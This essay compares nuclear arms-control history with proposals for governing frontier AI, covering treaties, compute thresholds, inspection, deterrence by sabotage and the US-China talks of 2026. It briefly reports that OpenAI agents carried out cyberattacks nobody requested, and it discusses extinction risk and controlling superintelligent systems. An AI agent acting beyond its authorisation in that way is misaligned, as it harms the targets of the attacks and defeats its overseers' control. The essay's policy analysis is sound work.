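The IAEA's record is the best argument for an AI inspectorate. The agency works in about 190 countries on a modest budget, and no government is known to have diverted a bomb's worth of material from a plant under full safeguards. But governments opened the agency 11 years before they signed the NPT, and until then it had few rules to enforce. An AI agency founded today would start in the same position. It could train inspectors and test equipment, but it could not find a developer in breach, because no international rule limits the size of training runs. If it also copied the IAEA's light treatment of the nuclear powers, it would inspect very little in the United States or China.

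The bargain proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues would supply the missing rule. The NPT is a favourable precedent because it shows that two rivals can cooperate against the spread of a weapon while they compete with each other. The United States and China might both want to keep terrorists and smaller states from getting a model that helps people make biological weapons, and they could agree on that without limiting their own research.

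Hatz reports the main objection, that a club of advanced countries may divide the world into those with the technology and those without, as critics say the nuclear regime did. The division could be sharper for AI. A country that signed the NPT could still have nuclear power, because ordinary reactor fuel is not bomb material, but the AI model a hospital wants for drug research may also be the one a weapon-maker wants. The leading countries could offer access over the internet and keep the weights, but other countries would depend on them and could lose access in a dispute.

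O'Keefe's Chips for Peace could start sooner because only the countries that control the chip supply need to agree. Nuclear exporters similarly drew up their list of controlled goods within months. Sharing the benefits would give other countries a reason to join instead of building their own supply chains.

Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent because it also spread the means to make bombs. Members of the chip-supplying group could reduce that risk by selling computing time, which they can cut off, instead of chips. Canada, by contrast, could not take back the reactor that produced India's plutonium. A bigger problem is that export restrictions don't slow the members and give China, the most important country outside the group, more reason to make its own chips.

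### A monopoly, a treaty and a threat

The case for an international monopoly on the most dangerous work has hardly changed since 1946. Any other laboratory that did this work would be in breach, whatever its purpose, and companies and countries would stop racing one another. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive this idea. They acknowledge that it would take a great deal of sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may need solutions on this scale.

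Two objections to giving an international laboratory a monopoly are specific to AI. Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, summarised by Hatz, found that Soviet spies had undermined the project's security. Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, which would leave rivals close behind the monopoly. Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that an international laboratory would be safe even without rivals, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human values.

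They therefore want to halt the work, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty is the only one of the six proposals that sets out all four parts of a regime in some detail. Its rule is a set of compute thresholds, and it combines inspectors with national intelligence to detect breaches. An executive council would govern it. The United States and China would be the only members at first, so that few governments would have to agree to change a threshold. Countries that stayed out could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and if those failed, the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence.

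To justify going so far, Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, far above the risk governments tolerate from nuclear power stations. They also argue that no country can remove the danger alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

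The MIRI team acknowledges that its proposed treaty would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, impose losses on industry and create some openings for authoritarian governments. Someone who thinks, as Anthropic's Amodei does, that careful developers can make the risk very small would find these drawbacks hard to justify. If both founding members had to agree before the council acted, either could block a finding against itself, much as Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council. The team also says that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and its paper includes a plan for building up to the full treaty in stages.

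Mutual Assured AI Malfunction avoids these difficulties by doing without an agreement. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be ruined. In the AI version, each power knows that its rivals can attack its data centres, so it does not seek dominance by building superintelligence alone. This could work between governments that would never admit each other's inspectors, using forces they already have. It would provide a consequence for seeking dominance, but no agreed rule and nobody to judge whether a country had broken one.

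The timing is harder than in the nuclear case. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, but here a government has to strike before its rival succeeds, using intelligence about activity inside a building. In 1949 American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came. A government that instead overestimated its rival's progress could attack a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model.

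Seth Baum and colleagues (2022) draw nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence. As Hatz describes their proposal, countries would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure, which might let rival AI powers coexist. The two schemes conflict, because if China would answer sabotage with force, an American threat of sabotage becomes less believable and racing to superintelligence becomes easier.

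### The case for domestic law first

A government cannot promise another government that its AI companies will obey a limit unless it has legal power over them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, relies on governments to collect declarations from companies. People who want domestic law first can also argue that one legislature acts faster than two rivals negotiate, and that the first AI inspectors would learn their job at home, where nobody suspects them of spying for a foreign power.

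In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more limited request. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would help governments detect breaches of any limit they agreed on.

In September Amodei took up the idea. Two things had persuaded him that developers had to slow down, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

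1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step would make the others verifiable. It is modeled on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic unilaterally committed to this step.

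At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

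David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

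He has a point about the threshold. At the speed assumed for an H100 chip in the previous section, 10²⁵ operations take about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. Those chips would cost around $90 million at the 2025 price, and a company could rent them for much less. As chips improve, more start-ups will cross the threshold. Congress could address this by letting a regulator raise it or by adding a test of what a model can do, so his objection is more a reason to amend the bill than to drop it.

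The charge of self-interest is harder to settle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. But Amodei does not ask for what a self-interested company would probably want, which is one federal law that replaces state laws and protects it from lawsuits. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter rules, and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages and agrees with them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

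The Trump administration's alternative is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

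Congress may want more, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any law must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Amodei with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would bring AI and advanced computing under comprehensive government control.

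### Would limits hand the lead to China?

Opponents of almost every one of these measures argue that if the United States holds back, China will overtake it. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*.

The argument is strong against a long American pause but weaker against a short wait. If the lead is about six months, as the MIRI team estimated in 2025, a one-year halt would eliminate it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of it, even if all progress stopped during the wait. Three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits would use up the whole lead if China kept going at full speed. In practice, the companies would do other research in the meantime, so the loss should be smaller.

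Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company acting alone seems to give up little, but it also seems to gain the world little time.

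Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which closely matched competitors pose particular dangers. In this model, spending on safety can even raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. By that reasoning, a law that only slows the leader could make the race closer and more dangerous.

Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. He supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act, that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking, and he believes the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This approach may work for domestic law, but for an international agreement it creates the problem that Boudreaux and colleagues saw in the Baruch Plan, because China would be negotiating limits on AI with a country trying to keep it behind.

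### Where governments stood in December 2026

No binding agreement between the leading AI powers limits the capability of frontier models or the compute used to train them, and no worldwide body inspects the companies that build them. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act binds companies that sell in its 27 member countries, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But the Act covers only the EU market, borrows from product safety rules, and does not cap what developers in the United States or China may train. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

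When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two governments' published texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump uses the terms interchangeably, so the difference probably matters little for a dialogue. It would matter a great deal in a treaty, because the definition would determine which systems the limits covered.

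*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) concludes that the arrangement is not arms control, because it has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's development of AI. The paper compares it instead to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and reduced the risk of accidental escalation. In its account of the September meeting, China also says that AI "must be kept under human control". This echoes a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

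Modest channels can last. The United States kept warning Russia of missile launches under their 1988 agreement after both had stopped exchanging data under New START. But the other side's satellites would detect a missile launch anyway. A government that hides an AI incident is much less likely to be found out, and the two countries would have to agree on what counts as an incident.

ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. This may prove harder than reporting incidents. Hatz summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding (2024) of how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology took more trust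 and close technical work, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing tests of frontier models carries the same risk, since describing how to find a dangerous ability can reveal how to produce it.

Trump and Xi remained far apart on AI at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but this is thin evidence of a new commitment, particularly as it also reported that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China shortly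 before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips among the disputes that the leaders left open.

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

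- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Britain has chosen the opposite order from Amodei and will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order suits a country with few frontier developers to regulate, but it makes British policy depend on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus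 and its declarations are not treaties, so even a successful compact would not be binding unless governments turned it into law.

The United Nations has built forums for discussing evidence and policy. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel assesses research on AI outside the military field and does not prescribe policy. The Security Council has met to discuss AI safety, but a binding resolution is unlikely because Trump rejects global regulation and the United States can veto one.

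The table compares these initiatives by the four parts of a regime. Amodei's outline would supply all four, but only under American law.

| Initiative | Rule | Way to see breaches | Body to judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None | Would support work on the tools | None | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None | Each government reports incidents | None | None |
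| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments by six companies | Internal controls and audits | Company boards | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Risk assessments and a wait between model generations | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies | US government | Government can block risky training |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Shared principles, with standards to follow | Incident reports and independent experts | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
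| UN panel and dialogue | None | Scientific assessments, not checks on compliance | None | None |

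## Where does the comparison break down?

No step that governments had taken by December 2026 copies a nuclear treaty, and several nuclear specialists think copying one would be a mistake. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argued against the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz, however, reviewed 43 studies and concludes that nuclear history is useful to people working on AI even where the two technologies differ.

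A difference between AI and nuclear weapons can invalidate one lesson from arms control without affecting another. For example, private companies build AI, which matters little for export controls on chips but a great deal for a treaty designed for governments that own the weapons.

### A general-purpose technology in private hands

Governments built the bomb and have kept control of it, whereas private firms build AI models, mostly for paying customers. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda writes that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private firms develop, make and distribute AI chips. At a discussion the federation held in February 2026, participants from government, industry and research put the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, at under $50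 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion.

American officials still use the Manhattan Project as a model. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI. Several participants in the February discussion objected that the US government isn't the main builder of these systems. It therefore can't manage them through central secrecy and direct control.

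Gibbons accepts one nuclear parallel, as a warning. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to strike first. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, when others misused it. If anything, the parallel understates the problem, because voters choose the president but have no say in who runs an AI company.

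The comparison with missile treaties breaks down most over private ownership. Reagan and Gorbachev could promise to destroy missiles because their governments owned them, but companies own the leading AI models. LaRoche and Panda argue in a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first.

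The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that private ownership of AI does not rule out inspection. Under the convention, governments passed laws that opened private factories to international inspectors. Having to pass such laws for AI would probably add years to the schedule.

A broader objection, published in AI Frontiers, is that basing policy on the nuclear analogy is "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. Scholars in Hatz's review tend to agree, for the same reason, that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race.

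The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker when applied to AI. In CyberScoop's July 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Carl Robichaud said that most countries value the IAEA for "the carrots", such as help with radiotherapy and nuclear power. He doubted that countries would need an agency's help to get the benefits of AI. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, suggested rewarding member countries with easier access to very capable models for peaceful work. That would attract governments only while they could not get an equally good model elsewhere.

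Some critics also say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI does not. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes that the nuclear line is clear. Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. India, for instance, called its 1974 bomb a peaceful explosive. Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

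Röhrlich is right about the history, but physics gave nuclear negotiators a fixed basis for negotiation. As Panda points out, physics let the IAEA define significant quantities of uranium and plutonium largely in advance. Nobody can do the same for compute, because data, training methods and system design also matter, and because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Governments could still negotiate a threshold for AI, but they would have to keep revising it.

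### Weights that anyone can copy

Panda and LaRoche, quoted by Gibbons, say the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve has "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world. Stealing 25 kg of uranium-235 gives a thief enough for about one bomb, while someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as there are chips available. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send a model with 100 billion two-byte weights in about 27 minutes. Scharre told CyberScoop that a single leak by one person would be enough.

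IAEA safeguards are based on material accounting, which can reveal that someone has removed 8 kg of plutonium from a store because the store is then 8 kg short. The same method would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model's weights, because the original would still be there.

Verified destruction worked for the INF missiles but fails for AI models, because an inspector who watched a company delete a model would learn nothing about copies elsewhere. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights in a 2024 study and thought such releases could undermine controls on hardware. They also noted that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

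Defenders of the comparison can answer that knowledge of how to build the bomb spread too, so governments controlled fissile material instead. Limits on chips and training runs follow the same logic and take effect before there are model weights to steal. After training, a company can keep the weights private and sell access online, which lets it watch for misuse and cut off customers.

This answer works for models that do not yet exist and for those whose owners guard them well, but not for models that are already public. DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of capable models, and no treaty could recall them. The missile and chemical treaties got rid of existing weapons, whereas an AI agreement would mostly have to prevent dangerous models from being trained or released.

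Nuclear practice does carry over to guarding model weights. The United States vets people who work with nuclear weapons under its Personnel Reliability Program. Panda acknowledges that the program has had lapses but considers the principle sound for sensitive uses of AI. Companies could similarly vet staff who have access to weights, though they should not expect too much from it, since Soviet spies got into Los Alamos.

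### No AI Hiroshima

After Hiroshima was destroyed, the whole world knew what an atomic bomb could do. Several studies in Hatz's review contrast the reaction to the bombing with today's disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead spread through armies and businesses gradually, as electricity and aviation did.

He adds that a sudden breakthrough might go unrecognised for a while. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles, but analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon, and well after 1949 President Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb. A successful training run gives off no particles, which makes it even harder to time the sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on.

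Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack question whether an AI disaster would be sudden. In *Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, they argue that harm from AI will look less like a nuclear attack and more like nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Nuclear winter would do much of its damage indirectly, for example through failed harvests in countries that no bomb had hit.

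In their account, AI already harms society through similar chains of effects. Disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and fake images and recordings weaken democratic debate. They warn that treating AI as a sudden threat could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous episodes of the nuclear arms race.

If they are right, AI may never create the kind of brief chance for radical plans that Zaidi and Dafoe saw in 1946.

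Röhrlich, however, considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some people involved in early nuclear policy did not think anyone could stop the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robichaud names the fear of a wave of new nuclear powers as a more immediate cause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American forecast that the cost of a bomb might fall by 50% to 80% added to that fear.

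A forecast helped bring about the treaty, but it was frightening because people already knew what a bomb had done to Hiroshima. The ozone agreement is a precedent for acting on slow damage. But scientists can measure ozone and CFCs in the air, and nobody has an equally clear measure of how much distrust AI has caused.

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert then on OpenAI's board, asked CyberScoop in 2023 whether the world had to wait for a catastrophe: "Can we not skip that step?" The nuclear record suggests that governments can agree on a first set of rules without a fresh disaster, but it gives less reason to expect strict rules without one. Exporters tightened their controls only after India's nuclear test, and the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

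### A lead that might be permanent

The missile treaties limited the arsenals of two countries that could each destroy the other. Neither country had much to fear if the other's arsenal was slightly larger, because both could still retaliate. Some governments and companies expect AI to be different because the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lead that nobody else could close.

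Such a lead might even upset nuclear deterrence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving a first strike to make retaliation almost certain. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February discussion worried that an attacker could use AI to find and destroy previously hidden weapons. Some countries might then feel pressure to use their weapons before they lost them.

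Parity matters most to the idea that rivals can agree to stop developing something. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The treaties in this history fit that finding. The superpowers gave up intermediate-range missiles but kept their long-range ones. The United States renounced biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones, and the 1963 test ban allowed testing to continue underground. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the contest with its rivals would see no substitute for it.

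A permanent lead would also weaken punishment. Sanctions or a rival build-up can deter a country from cheating only if the harm they do outweighs what it expects to gain, and a country with a decisive advantage might be able to ignore both. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating before it succeeded, so the IAEA's idea of timely warning is still useful. If a secret training run took 100 days and inspectors were sure to find it at a monthly check, other governments would have about 70 days to respond, whereas finding it on day 99 would leave them almost no time.

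Governments may be wrong about how decisive a lead is. Even when only the United States had the bomb, it could not make the Soviet Union accept its terms. If the American lead over China in AI is only about six months, as MIRI estimated, both governments have reason to fear coming second. That fear could make a limit attractive to both, but it could also make them hurry.

How far the comparison holds depends largely on what advanced AI would do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. Overall, the collection judges traditional arms control ill-suited to the problem and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

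Which nuclear precedent applies depends on what advanced AI would make possible. If it would let one country dominate, Washington and Beijing are in something like the position of 1946, when the Soviet Union was behind and refused to stop. If it would mainly help terrorists and small states build weapons, they share an interest like the one that led the superpowers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both could be true, in which case the two governments might agree to keep dangerous models from everyone else while continuing to race each other. The nuclear record supports that kind of agreement much better than a halt. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which of non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is most feasible.

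### Danger without diversion

IAEA inspectors check whether all of a country's nuclear material is in its proper place. A similar inspection of an AI company could confirm that it had used its chips exactly as declared and still miss a dangerous model, because a model can be dangerous while doing its ordinary job. For example, nobody had diverted the OpenAI agents whose unrequested cyberattacks helped persuade Amodei that developers had to slow down.

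This is a more basic problem for the usual proposal of an IAEA for AI than slow negotiations or weak penalties, because an agency could do the IAEA's job perfectly and leave the risk unchanged. The best reply is to draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations instead. A power station can melt down without anyone stealing anything, so governments regulate how operators design and run it.

Hatz describes the research on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic. Three proposals from it show what regulators could borrow:

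- Wasil, Clymer and colleagues would make developers show that certain risks stay below a level set in advance, as modern nuclear safety rules do. The burden of proof then falls on the company instead of the regulator.
- Trout examines nuclear liability law, which often holds the operator responsible for an accident, limits the amount it has to pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.
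- Ortega would have companies decide beforehand which events count as incidents they must report.

Panda attributes the Cuban Missile Crisis and other close calls largely to misperception, poor communication and bad incentives. He therefore wants AI developers to build a safety culture as well as work on alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals people intend.

The reply is a good defense of the nuclear comparison for domestic law, but a much weaker one for international agreements. Altman's suggestion of an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fits this danger better than his more famous suggestion of an IAEA. But an unsafe model running in one country can harm people in another, whatever their own regulator requires. Governments would need to check one another's safety rules, and would then face the problem of judging what a model will do.

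### Counting warheads and judging models

Inspectors under New START could count the re-entry vehicles on an opened missile, but nobody can tell what an AI model will do by inspecting its weights. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion called AI models "spiky" because they are very good at some tasks, unexpectedly bad at others, and sensitive to small changes in context. They thought the science of evaluating frontier models was in its early stages and that it would be hard to certify a model as safe in general.

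Nuclear inspectors can sample containers efficiently because they have a list of all the containers, but nobody has a list of everything people might ask an AI model to do. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every million tasks. Testers who try 10,000 random tasks have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen, and they would need about three million tasks for a 95 percent chance. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

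Lin (2025) thinks international limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because verifying them would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. However, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may have greater potential in this area than in other areas of AI. The two views are compatible if governments settle for promises they cannot check, such as the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons.

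Researchers who want stronger checks usually propose measuring something else. Baker and others would count chips and check what they compute. Hickey, in a study that Hatz reviews, draws on the INF Treaty to recommend making permitted AI systems technically easier to distinguish from restricted ones. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk could distinguish legal missiles from banned ones because its designers knew which dimension to measure. Nobody has found a comparable measurement for AI, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be both hard to classify and in use almost everywhere.

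SALT I is a closer precedent. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, and both governments then added warheads. A limit on compute would likewise restrict what inspectors can count but leave developers free to get more capability from each chip. SALT I was still worth having, and the counting rules of 1979 partly closed the loophole. Closing it for AI would require better tests of models, and Daley warns that giving a rival enough access to run those tests would expose more secrets.

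### Which lessons survive

Hatz argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook three uses of nuclear history that do not depend on close similarity. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a contest precisely, and examples of what to avoid. It also makes bold ideas respectable. An international AI laboratory is easier to discuss because a government once proposed international ownership of uranium mines.

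This supports studying nuclear history more than copying nuclear institutions, and many of the critics object mainly to the copying. Hatz also included only works that draw on a nuclear case or theory to offer insights for AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a case or theory. That favoured a positive answer, because people who think the comparison is useless seldom write the kind of study that was included.

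Warnings based on the nuclear comparison also depend on similarity more than Hatz allows. Differences between the technologies can be enough to argue that a nuclear method will fail for AI. But Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan is a reason to expect China to reject an unequal AI treaty only if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter.

The table sorts the main lessons according to how well they hold up.

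| Lesson from earlier regimes | Does it hold for AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on verification before governments want a treaty | Yes | The equipment takes years to develop, whoever builds the models |
| Let members tighten limits without a new treaty | Yes, and it matters more | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Inspect private industry through national laws | Yes | The chemical treaty already does it |
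| Limit what a visit reveals | Yes, and it is harder | A visitor who gets the weights can copy the whole model |
| Control the supply of an essential input | Partly | It works before training, but cannot recall published weights |
| Cooperate with a rival against the spread of a weapon | Partly | It needs a shared fear of third parties, and the rewards for joining are weaker |
| Regulate dangerous civilian plants | Partly | It suits domestic law, but regulators need better tests of models |
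| Set equal limits for two rivals | Only if neither expects a decisive lead | Missile treaties left both countries able to retaliate |
| Account for every item and verify its destruction | For chips, but not for models | Copying leaves the original in place |
| Treat correct use of declared material as proof of safety | No | A model can do harm without any diversion |

A few nuclear practices depend even less on AI resembling nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a position between the critics and the enthusiasts and recommends reciprocal risk reduction, shared norms and networks of experts. McNamara also revives a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which a government takes a small step and invites its rival to match it. Bush and Gorbachev did something similar on a large scale in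 1991. Participants in the February discussion also favoured small agreements and regular meetings of experts, and doubted that anyone could create a complete AI counterpart to the non-proliferation regime.

Expert networks may be weaker for AI than they were for nuclear arms control. McNamara points out that AI specialists have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did. American and Soviet seismologists disagreed along national lines in 1959 even without a commercial stake. An AI expert whose employer stands to gain or lose from a threshold would have a commercial reason, as well as a national one, to favour a particular number.
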